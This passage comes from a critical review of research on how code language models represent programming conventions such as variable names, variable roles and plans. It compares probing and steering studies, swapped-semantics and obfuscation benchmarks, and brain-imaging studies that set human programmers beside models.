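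The study shows that models use names as evidence, which is sensible only because most programmers follow the naming convention. It can't show how often names determine a prediction, because Lucchetti and Guha kept editing the code until the model made a wrong prediction. It also doesn't show that hidden states represent whether a name is bad. The new names were arbitrary, so they were uninformative rather than false.

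The steering direction may still partly represent how normal the code looks, because the original programs were in most of the models' training data and the edited ones looked unusual. Researchers could check this by measuring how strongly the direction appears in the hidden states of programs that break other conventions.

### Names that don't match their function

To recognise a misleading name, a model needs separate information about the name and about what the variable does. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* provides good evidence that models have information about what variables do. It trained linear probes on five models to detect the 11 variable roles, such as the gatherer, the role of a running total. The probes read the hidden state just after the statement or loop header that reveals the role, and they had to distinguish variables with the role from similar variables without it.

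The probes' average AUC was about 0.91 in every model. On the programs used to test renaming, giving the variables neutral names lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, to about 0.88. A classifier that read only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49, which is chance. The variable's own name therefore contributed little to the probes' performance, although the other names and any comments stayed in place.

In a harder test, the probe had to tell an original program from an edited version in which the variable no longer had the role. It was right 50% to 59% of the time at the variable's own name and 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. This is expected, since the model reads `total` before it reads `+ num`. The probes were better at ranking the two programs than at giving a yes-or-no answer for each one, and they wrongly detected the role in about 70% of the edited programs.

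None of these tests set a variable's name against its function. A suitable test needs only two names and two jobs:

| Name | Keeps a running total | Keeps the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | name fits | name misleads |
| `largest` | name misleads | name fits |

Each name misleads in half of the programs that use it, and each job is paired with a misleading name half of the time, so neither the name nor the job alone reveals whether they match. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already compared the two. If the hidden state stored only the name along one direction and the job along another, no weighted sum of them could separate the programs in which the name fits from those in which it misleads.

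*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* also tested steering. Adding the direction for a role often changed the roles of variables in the code a model wrote, but it often made the code incorrect too. Among the changed programs that still passed their tests, the role directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. The models hold information about what variables do, but nobody has yet shown that this information controls how they write code.

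### Steering style and readability

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, looked for directions for good naming, plentiful comments and simple control flow in three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of solutions to short Python exercises. In one pair, the function that reverses the words in a string is called `reverse_words` in one version and `r_w` in the other.

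Adding the naming direction made the models more likely to answer correctly when asked whether a program had good or bad naming. It also raised the probability that all three models assigned to well-named code relative to badly named code (p < 0.001). Adding all three directions at carefully chosen strengths reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about which program is correct by 0.28% to 0.95%.

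These results make it plausible that style is steerable, but they are weaker evidence for a representation of good naming than they seem. Answering questions about names differs from choosing them, and the correctness test didn't run any code that the steered models wrote. The main experiments include no random directions for comparison. In the example pair, the good name is also longer and repeats words from the task, "reverse words in a given string", so a direction for length or for repeating the task's words would look like a direction for good naming.

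The way Gao and colleagues calculated the directions is also puzzling. Like Lucchetti and Guha, they took the differences between the hidden states for good and bad versions, but they then subtracted the average difference and kept the direction along which the remainder varied most. If good naming shifted every pair in the same way, subtracting the average would remove that shift. The remainder reflects only how the pairs differ from one another, which might be in the length of the names.

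Steering along a direction identified for something other than style can also change a model's coding style. *The Value Axis* (2026) studied a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. Without steering, the model solved one programming problem with type hints and no comments. Steering towards low value added long comments, while steering towards high value removed the type hints but kept the algorithm. This is a single example, but it shows why a change in the number of comments is poor evidence that a direction represents commenting style.

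Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered choices that a team's house style might specify, such as whether to draw charts with Matplotlib or Seaborn. They averaged hidden states over prompts that asked for each option and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. Steering shifted three models towards the chosen option when the prompt expressed no preference, and often even when the prompt asked for the opposite. Common libraries were easier to induce than rare ones, and strong steering made the code repetitive or incomplete. Choosing a library is narrower than following a convention, although Rahman and colleagues call these preferences code style. The direction could work just by making the library's name more likely in the first `import` line.

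The evidence on the rest of house style comes from the code models write. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) ran 160 two-step sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that examples in the prompt set the style of the first program well, while short instructions kept the style most stable when the model later extended that program. Some part of the hidden states must carry the style from the examples to the new code, but no published study seems to have located it.

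Code smells are signs of poor design, such as an overlong function. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, to find smells in code. All four found over 80% of overlong methods and overlarge classes, but they were much worse at finding smells that depend on context, such as a design in which one small change requires edits in many places. A model can easily detect length without representing anything about good design, so context-dependent smells are a better test of whether it represents the convention.

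### The five rules of discourse

For most of Soloway and Ehrlich's rules, researchers have not looked inside a model at all:

| Rule | Evidence from hidden states | Evidence from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A name should reflect its variable's function | indirect | good |
| Code should contain nothing useless | none found | limited |
| A variable initialised by assignment should change by assignment | none found | none found |
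| Code should not do double duty in a non-obvious way | none found | indirect |
| `IF` is for bodies that run once, `WHILE` for bodies that may repeat | none found | none found |

The first rule has the most support. Models assign higher probability to fitting names, and *When Names Disappear* (2025) and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) examine how much models depend on names when explaining code. A variable's role can be read from a model's internal representations even without an informative name, and Troshin and Chirkova's probes could partly predict a hidden name from how the program used the variable. Models therefore have the information needed to detect a mismatch between a variable's name and its role, but whether they compare the two remains untested.

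The evidence on useless code comes from work on dead code. *DCE-LLM* (2025) distinguishes unused code, whose result the program never needs, from unreachable code, which can never run. It notes that even GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise unreachable branches when looking for security flaws. But recognising dead code is only half of the rule against useless code, since expert readers also assume that everything in a program is needed. A probe could look for this assumption by checking whether testing if a variable is negative changes what the hidden states contain about that variable's possible values.

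The closest evidence on double duty, where one piece of code does two jobs, is Wang and Barr's program for calculating the day of the week. It stores a table of month offsets in a string of characters, and all five developers who rated it gave it the lowest score. Wang and Barr's formula also rated it hard to read, and one of the formula's surprisal measures targets such strange constants. The program is therefore unusual by the model's standards, but this doesn't show that the model recognizes the double duty.

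The rule about `IF` and `WHILE` would be among the easiest to test, because a single word can break it, as in the loop that caps a prison sentence:

```python
while years > 99:
    years = 99
```

If the second line were `years = years - 10`, the `while` would be necessary, because the program might have to subtract more than once. A probe that read the hidden state after the second line would have to combine the keyword with the body to tell the two programs apart. Researchers could then remove the direction the probe found, ask the model to tidy the code, and see whether the model still replaced the unnecessary `while` and kept the necessary one.

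## What happens when code breaks the conventions?

When a loop keeps its sum in a variable called `total`, a model will get the same answer whether it works out what the loop does or assumes that it does what such loops usually do. If the sum is in a variable called `largest`, or if the plus sign means minus, the two approaches can give different answers. Researchers can see which answer the model gives without looking at its hidden states, so the test also works on commercial models.

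### Swapped function names

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the first line below, `sum` finds the largest number in a list and `max` adds the list up:

```python
sum, max = max, sum

def highest(scores):
    "Return the highest score."
    return sum(scores)
```

The last line looks wrong but is correct. The program breaks the rule that a function's name should reflect what it does. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) built 1,000 such tests from real functions on GitHub. Before each function, they added a line that swapped two built-ins that the function used. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, and to a corrected version.

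Every model always preferred the wrong version. Larger models preferred it more strongly in Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3 family. Models specialised for code did not show this trend, so the paper's title describes only some of its results.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that the models rely on shallow word associations and don't understand Python's semantics. The probability test alone can't support that conclusion, because it measures the probability a model assigns to text. Programmers almost never swap `sum` and `max`, and the wrong version was real code from popular repositories that the models may have seen in training. A larger model that had memorised more of that code would score worse for this reason alone.

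A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Two early Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the code that would normally be right, rather than merely being confused by the swap.

### Changed rules

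Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the swap test on newer models, but Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested 11 more recent ones on a related task. They gave each model a short program in a small version of C, together with formal rules that define what every symbol in the language does. A simplified rule for addition looks like this:

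$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The part below the line describes one step of a run, in which the program reaches a sum of two numbers and replaces it with $v_3$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the current values of the variables. The part above the line shows how to compute $v_3$. Putting a minus sign above the line is enough to change what the plus sign means.

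In the "swapped" version of the language, plus and minus exchange meanings, as do multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". Consider this loop:

```c
total = 0;
i = 1;
while (i <= 3) {
    total = total + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Under the usual rules, `total` ends at 6. Under the swapped rules, `<=` means "greater than or equal to". Since 1 is less than 3, the loop never runs and `total` stays at 0. A model that recognised a running total but ignored the swapped rules would answer 6.

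As a control, a third version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which have no usual meaning in code. If models failed only because following formal rules is hard, they should do about as badly with the new symbols as with the swapped ones.

The table shows how often some of the models correctly predicted the final values of all the variables. The programs were adapted from human solutions to coding problems. They had a median length of 19 lines and used random strings as variable names.

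| Model | No rules given | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 77% | 48% | 2% |

Most models did much worse with swapped symbols than with new ones, so the familiar meanings must have interfered. The models could read the rules, because when Thimmaiah and colleagues had them match rules to English descriptions, most scored nearly perfectly, even for the swapped version.

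The paper's title is too general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was hardly affected by the swap on these programs. Other models' failures depended partly on how the rules were written. QwQ scored 7% with the fine-grained rules in the table but 71% with a second set, written in a system called K, in which each step covers more of a run. QwQ could therefore often override the usual meanings, but not reliably.

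Swapped rules lowered accuracy again on longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini scored 69% under the usual rules and 39% or 26% under the swapped ones, depending on which set of rules it was given. Models struggled to predict every step of a run, not just the final values, even for short programs. Only four models got a whole run right, and Gemini did best, with 32% under the usual fine-grained rules and 35% under the swapped ones. Its main difficulty on this task was evidently the length of the answer rather than the unusual meanings.

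A language can also be unfamiliar without contradicting anything a model has learned. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 problems in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in the strange languages. This shows how much their skill depends on the language, but it is weaker evidence about conventions, because most human programmers would also struggle to write Brainfuck.

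### New names in ordinary programs

Renaming variables is a milder test, since the program's behaviour and the language's rules stay the same. *When Names Disappear* had four models reason step by step to predict the output of 96 competition programs. The programs had their original names, numbered placeholders such as `var1`, look-alike strings such as a row of 1s, or misleading names. A function that adds numbers might be called `compute_max`.

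| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Misleading variable names did surprisingly little harm. Nearly identical names harmed every model the most, probably because it is hard to keep track of several such variables. That is a problem of legibility and doesn't show that the models had relied on what the names meant.

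The original names may also have helped some models recall memorised answers. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alikes and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Part of a drop after renaming can therefore occur because the model no longer recalls a memorised answer.

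Meaningless names hurt GPT-4o's summaries of larger classes much more than its summaries of competition programs. Its scores, which were also graded by GPT-4o, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for the classes but only from 73.4 to 70.1 for the competition programs. In one class, it no longer recognised a Minesweeper game and described the updates to a grid line by line. Competition programs often use standard algorithms, and a model that knew these algorithms as programming plans could recognise them by their structure. The structure of a grid of numbers doesn't identify the game as Minesweeper, so a human reader wouldn't recognise it either.

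The most capable models tested this way are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, had 14 models predict the output of short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. They replaced all the names in each function with names picked at random from the common ones in 50 large Python projects, so the new names looked natural but had nothing to do with the function. In a separate test, they kept the names and edited the code without changing its behavior, such as by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or inserting code that does nothing. Inserting such code breaks another rule of discourse, that a program should contain nothing useless.

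| Model | Original | New names | Edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76% | about 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.2's drop may not reflect strong dependence on names, because the model did almost as badly when the code was unchanged and only the input was new. In that test, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini's stayed above 99%. GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the benchmark's published answers, in which case any change to the question would lower its accuracy.

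The models' settings could also have affected the results. Spiess and colleagues used each model's defaults, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 96.6% on the new inputs, 17 points above GPT-5.2. They suggest that compressing the smaller model may have made it more robust. A simpler explanation would be that GPT-5.2's default settings allowed little or no reasoning before it answered. Running it again with more reasoning would settle this. Until then, Gemini 3 Pro's result is better evidence of what a leading model can do, and it handled irrelevant names almost perfectly.

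### Students and models on the same programs

People also make mistakes on unconventional code, so a model's errors are easier to interpret beside human ones. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested 50 undergraduates in computer science on 20 short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript. Obfuscation means making code harder to read without changing what it does. Each function came in five versions:

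- the original, with its own name replaced by a neutral one such as `myFunct`
- one with uninformative names
- one with misleading names
- one with "flattened" control flow, which cuts the function into small blocks and uses extra code to run them in the right order
- one with both uninformative names and flattened control flow

Each student had 75 minutes to predict the output of 12 functions, using pencil and paper but no computer tools. No student saw two versions of the same function. The students gave 600 answers, and 36.5% were correct.

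In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same functions to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Four were reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One was a general chat model, Llama, and two were specialised for code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with students grouped by self-reported experience.

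| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| **Other models** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
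| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| **Students** | | | | | |
| All | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| Most experienced | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

Uninformative names hardly affected the two strongest models, but misleading names lowered the scores of both by 11 or 12 percentage points. The most experienced students scored 15 points higher with misleading names than with the original ones. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts reason from a program's structure, while its names mislead models.

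The students' improvement is weak evidence for that. The percentages represent 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with misleading names. If misleading names had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than one time in five. Students needed only to report more than a year of experience to count as "most experienced", and on the original code they did slightly worse than the intermediate group.

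The effect of misleading names also differed by language. The students as a whole fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 50% in Python. DeepSeek's distilled model fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% in Python. The students and the model dropped by about the same amount in JavaScript, so the contrast between them comes from Python. With only ten functions in each language, a few unusual ones could explain that contrast.

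The researchers drew the new names at random from other code on a single subject, so a function for a number sequence became `smoothArea` and its input became `_lastNSecs`. These names are irrelevant to the function but not especially deceptive. Calling a running total `largest` would be more deceptive, because it would point to a different programming plan. A reader may find an irrelevant name easier to dismiss.

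The models' scores are averages over 21 kinds of prompt, some of which deliberately made the task harder, for example by limiting the answer to 50 tokens. Phi-4 Mini got none of the original functions right with a plain request, but 65% right when the prompt included a solved example and told it to trace the code line by line. Its low average is therefore a poor measure of what it can understand. SmolLM3 scored 25% with a plain request whether the names were original or misleading, but with the longer prompt, misleading names lowered its score from 55% to 25%.

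Le and colleagues also checked whether the same items were difficult for models and students. The rank correlation between model and student accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models. For the other three, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, but its answers were almost always wrong.

These correlations are probably too low, because each version of a function had only about six student answers, too few to measure its difficulty well. They also don't show that broken conventions affect models and people in the same way. Some functions, such as one that can only be solved by adding up a long series of numbers, are harder than others in any version, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Correlating the changes in difficulty would be more informative, because it would test whether the functions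 that became harder for students when the names were misleading also became harder for the models.

The researchers looked for a human mistake, confident misreading, in which a reader trusts a false name and answers without checking. On a separate set of 50 programs, they measured the confidence of nine models as the average probability each gave to the tokens it wrote. Compared with uninformative names, misleading names raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers on 24 programs and lowered it on 26. Confident errors became more common mainly when a false name was far from the original in meaning and the model was also unusually uncertain around the names it wrote.

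### Why experience hurt in 1984 and may help here

In Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 study, experts lost their advantage over novices when programs were unplan-like. Even if the most experienced students do better with misleading names, both results can be true, because different ways of reading help in the two tasks.

Soloway and Ehrlich's programmers had to supply a missing line, so they depended on expectations that failed on unplan-like programs. The students had the complete program and a specific input, so they could ignore every name and follow the values.

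The programs also broke different conventions. Renaming the variables leaves the plan intact, and an experienced reader can still recognise it. The averaging program that starts its counter at −1 alters the plan itself. Flattening the control flow is closer to altering the plan, since it scatters the familiar structure, and the most experienced students did not clearly score better on the flattened code than they did on the original.

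Names that are obviously strange may also prompt readers to slow down. In the student study, answers took an average of 140 seconds for the original programs and about a minute longer for the altered ones. When names were misleading, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, which was not usually true of the other versions. A counter that starts at −1 is less conspicuous, and a programmer who expects 0 may not notice that anything needs checking.

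Models may change their approach in a similar way. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model traced a program step by step after the researchers removed its descriptive method name. They had also added useless code and changed the control flow, so the missing name may not be the reason.

None of these studies gave models Soloway's task. For a direct comparison, researchers could show a model the unplan-like averaging program without the line that sets the counter's starting value, and ask it to fill in that line. If the model wrote `count = 0`, it would be making the same mistake as the experts. Researchers would have to write new programs, because the originals have been in print for decades and models may have been trained on text about them.

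### What the answers can't show

When a model gets a swapped program wrong, we can't tell why from its answer alone. Its hidden states may never have recorded that `sum` now finds the largest number. They may have recorded this but influenced the output less than the usual meaning of `sum` did. Or the model might have found the right answer in its middle layers and lost it later, as Chen and colleagues saw in ordinary arithmetic programs. In the type prediction experiments, steering corrected many of the wrong answers that models gave after renaming, which shows that a model can fail on odd-looking code even when it has the information it needs.

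In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that when Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed code, it often kept a false name but correctly described the operation in a comment beside it. Someone who checked only the names would have concluded that the model had misunderstood the code.

Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a reasoning model can write "here, plus means minus" in its chain of thought and attend to that sentence at each plus sign. It would then answer correctly even if its hidden states at the plus sign still mostly represented addition.

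The swapped built-ins would be a good case for studying a model's internal representations. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary programs to predict, from the hidden state at a function call, whether the program is about to add up a list or find its largest value. The training programs would have to vary enough that the probe couldn't rely on the words `sum` and `max`. The researcher would then apply the probe to programs that begin with the swap. If the probe's output at `sum(scores)` was "largest" and the model still predicted the total, the model would have represented the new meaning but failed to use it. If the output was "adding", either information about the swap never reached that part of the hidden state or the model stores the new meaning in a form the probe did not learn to read. Copying the hidden state from an ordinary call to `max` into the same position would help separate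 these cases by showing whether the later layers can produce the right answer when they receive the usual representation of "largest".

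## Do models and programmers process code alike?

Some models and students have trouble with the same obfuscated programs, but they may process those programs differently. Researchers can compare them more closely by measuring how each arrives at an answer. They record people's brain activity and eye movements, and for models they use perplexity, hidden states and attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token.

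### Brain imaging of programmers

Most of these brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. When a brain area becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows into it, and the signal rises over several seconds. fMRI can show which areas respond more to one program than to another, but it is too slow to follow a reader from word to word.

Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, used fMRI to look for the effects of beacons and plans. Their 11 participants were eight students and three professional programmers. Before the scan, the participants studied short Java methods with ordinary names and layout. One method computed an average, using a counter and a running total in a single loop. In the scanner, they saw altered versions and had 30 seconds to decide whether each did the same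 job as a method they had studied. Some versions kept the beacons, while others scrambled them, turning `arrayAverage` into `ayyaoAwyyaky`. Half the versions had odd line breaks instead of the normal layout.

For comparison, the participants also worked out the output of methods whose names revealed nothing about their purpose, which forced them to read statement by statement. Several brain areas were significantly less active when the participants judged the methods they had studied than when they read statement by statement. Siegmund and colleagues concluded that beacons and other cues to meaning make comprehension more efficient. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. The participants had trained for only one of them, and recognising a familiar method may take less work than computing an output.

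Comparing the four altered versions, a fairer test of beacons, showed no significant effect of names or layout. The study may have been too small to detect one. The scrambling was also incomplete, because the published example still has variables called `sum` and `average`.

Siegmund and colleagues expected brain areas involved in memory to become active when a reader recognised a plan, but found no such activation. They suggested three explanations: the participants weren't expert enough to have plans, plans use the same brain areas as the rest of comprehension, or the theory is wrong. Their experiment couldn't decide between these, because every version of a method followed the same plan. Researchers who compare brains with models therefore have no established brain signal for plans.

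Anatomists associate some of the areas active in this study with language. Such labels can mislead, as Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers*, because the brain's language system lies close to the multiple-demand system, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of difficult problem. The boundary varies between people, so a spot that handles language in one person may belong to the multiple-demand system in another. The researchers therefore located both systems in each participant, using a sentence-reading task and a spatial memory task, before showing any code.

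The 24 Python programmers and 19 users of ScratchJr, a visual programming language for children, then solved short problems. Code strongly activated the multiple-demand system in both groups. In the language system, Python code produced a weaker response than sentences but a stronger one than meaningless words, while ScratchJr code produced no stronger response than meaningless words. For participants who knew no Japanese, replacing English variable names with Japanese ones did not significantly change the language system's response (p = 0.84). Understanding a short program therefore seems to have more in common with solving a problem than with reading prose. These results don't settle whether people use plans, since plans could also help with problem-solving.

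### Responses to confusing code

Electroencephalography (EEG) is much faster than fMRI because it records electrical activity at the scalp. Combined with eye tracking, it can show how the brain responds just after a programmer looks at a piece of code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings from an earlier experiment on 24 programmers with a model's perplexity on the same code.

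The material consisted of 72 pairs of short Java snippets. One member of each pair contained an "atom of confusion", a small, legal construct that programmers often misread. The other did the same thing more plainly:

| Atom of confusion | Confusing version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Increment inside an expression | `int R = 3 + V1++;` | `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;` |
| Repeated assignment | `R = 3; R = 2;` | `R = 2;` |
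| Number format that hides the bits | `12 & 3;` | `0b1100 & 0b0011;` |

The first two atoms resemble violations of the rules of discourse. In the first, `V1++` does double duty by supplying a value and changing the variable. In the second, the assignment of 3 is useless.

The brain measure was the late frontal positivity, a voltage change at the front of the head about 400 to 800 milliseconds after the eyes land on the construct. In studies of ordinary language, it occurs when a sentence strongly suggests one ending but ends in a different but still plausible way, so it seems to reflect a broken expectation and not just effort. For the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Abdelsalam and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any token in the construct. In one pair, this peak rose from 1 in the clean version to 555 in the confusing one, so the probability the model gave its least expected token fell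 from near certainty to about 0.2%.

Peak perplexity was generally higher for the atoms than for their clean counterparts (effect size 0.45). Constructs with higher perplexity tended to produce a larger brain response among the confusing snippets, with a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with only 0.05 among the clean ones.

To test whether the two measures also agreed on location, the researchers searched for perplexity peaks without using the atoms' locations. After they filtered out peaks on variable names and some other kinds, the search found 46 of the 72 atoms, but it also flagged 27 of the 72 clean counterparts. It found almost as many regions in the clean snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115), so perplexity peaks are not very selective for confusing code. However, some of the flagged clean code may have been mildly confusing, because perplexity in the flagged regions correlated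 with the brain response in clean snippets (0.31) as well as confusing ones (0.37).

Abdelsalam and colleagues found evidence that models and people respond to some of the same unexpected constructs in code. Their data support this better than their broader conclusion that the same code confuses both similarly. Five other models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters, gave very similar results, so the match doesn't require the abilities of a strong code model. It may not require a representation of programming plans either, since an increment inside a larger expression could be unexpected simply because it is rare, and names such as `V1` and `R` reveal little about a program's purpose.

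### Mapping between brain activity and models

Other researchers have directly compared brain activity with a model's internal representations. *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks* (Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues, 2022) used the Python recordings from the study of the language system. Each participant had solved 72 problems, made up of 48 programs of three to ten lines and 24 English descriptions of programs.

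For each participant, they trained a linear map from brain activity to a model's vector for the same program. The map $W$ minimises

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds the brain activity for one program, and the same row of $Y$ holds the model's vector. The second term penalises large weights, which matters because there were about 1,000 brain measurements per region but at most 72 problems. The researchers tested each map on held-out programs by comparing how closely its prediction matched the right vector with how closely it matched other programs' vectors.

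For every model, maps from both the multiple-demand and language systems did better than maps trained on shuffled labels. The study also used a much tougher baseline, which assigned a random vector to each token and added up the vectors in each program. This sum reflects which tokens occur but not their order or meaning. Only three of the eight models matched activity in the multiple-demand system significantly better than this baseline did, and one of the three was a simple word count. Most of the match could therefore come from vocabulary.

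Srikant and colleagues found a hint of further similarity when they ranked properties of code, such as control flow and the number of steps in a run, by how easily a classifier could read them. The ranking was the same for the multiple-demand system and three of the transformers. But there were only a few properties to rank, and the random-token baseline also predicted them very well. All the models are now old, so the study is more useful for its baseline than as evidence about current models.

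*Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (Karas, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) extended this approach to people writing code and prose. The study used fMRI recordings of 23 students who had typed answers to nine C++ questions and nine prose questions inside a scanner, with one minute for each. A typical coding task was to write a function that tests whether a number is positive.

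The scanner took an image every 0.8 seconds. For each image, Karas and colleagues gave a code model the question, the student's answer so far and the keys the student was pressing. They took a vector from inside the model and trained a linear map to predict activity at 131,065 points in the brain from it. They also included the number of keys pressed, to account for finger movements. They trained each map on 90% of the images, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for six models, eight layers per model and 25 combinations of settings.

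The measure for each student was the average correlation between predicted and actual activity over the 10,000 best-predicted points. The correlations are on a transformed scale that stretches high values slightly. Depending on the model, the average was 0.54 to 0.58 for code and 0.46 to 0.49 for prose. The difference was highly significant in every model.

That significance is misleading because the tests counted the 25 combinations of settings as separate observations, although all of them used the same students. The tests show that the result doesn't depend on the settings, but not that it would hold for other people. When Karas and colleagues compared the students' averages for code and prose, the difference was not significant (p = 0.060). The title's "stronger alignment" is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on a larger sample.

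The size of the correlations is also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the 10,000 best points using the same test images on which they reported the scores. Each test had about 68 images. Even if the predictions were unrelated to brain activity and the images were independent, the 10,000 best points would have an average correlation of about 0.23 by chance. The real chance level is probably higher, because blood oxygen changes slowly, which makes consecutive images similar. Karas and colleagues report no baseline with shuffled data or random token vectors, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from the models' representations.

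Two other results count against a match at the level of plans. All eight layers, including the first, predicted brain activity about equally well, although information about a program's purpose is easiest to read from middle and later layers. The match was also not significantly closer for students who answered more coding questions correctly. It was weaker for students who deleted more of what they typed (correlation −0.53), perhaps because the text on the screen then reflected their thinking less closely.

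The study also ran a simple test of anticipation in people by adding the keys a student was about to press to the model's prompt. Predictions for code were best with no future keys or only the next 0.8 seconds of them, while predictions for prose were best with the next 2.4 seconds. This doesn't show that programmers think less far ahead, because a programmer can plan a whole function without having decided on the next few keys.

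The paper emphasises the right frontal pole, an area involved in holding on to intentions, because it contained the largest number of well-predicted points. But the region is large, and when the researchers adjusted for size, the left superior parietal lobule ranked first for code in all three models they checked. The original ranking is therefore weak evidence that models and programmers keep track of goals in the same way.

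### Where people and models direct attention

A match in attention would be easier to interpret because it concerns particular words. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two programmers mark the essential words in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks. The programmers marked an average of 7 out of about 30 words per description. The researchers then estimated which words mattered most when six models generated the code.

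The researchers used 12 methods to estimate which words in the description most influenced each model. Some methods used the model's attention weights, while others changed or deleted words and measured how much the output changed. The table compares the top ten tokens for each model with the programmers' choices. An agreement score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

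| Model | Tasks solved | Replacing words | Deleting words | Attention in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 | not available |

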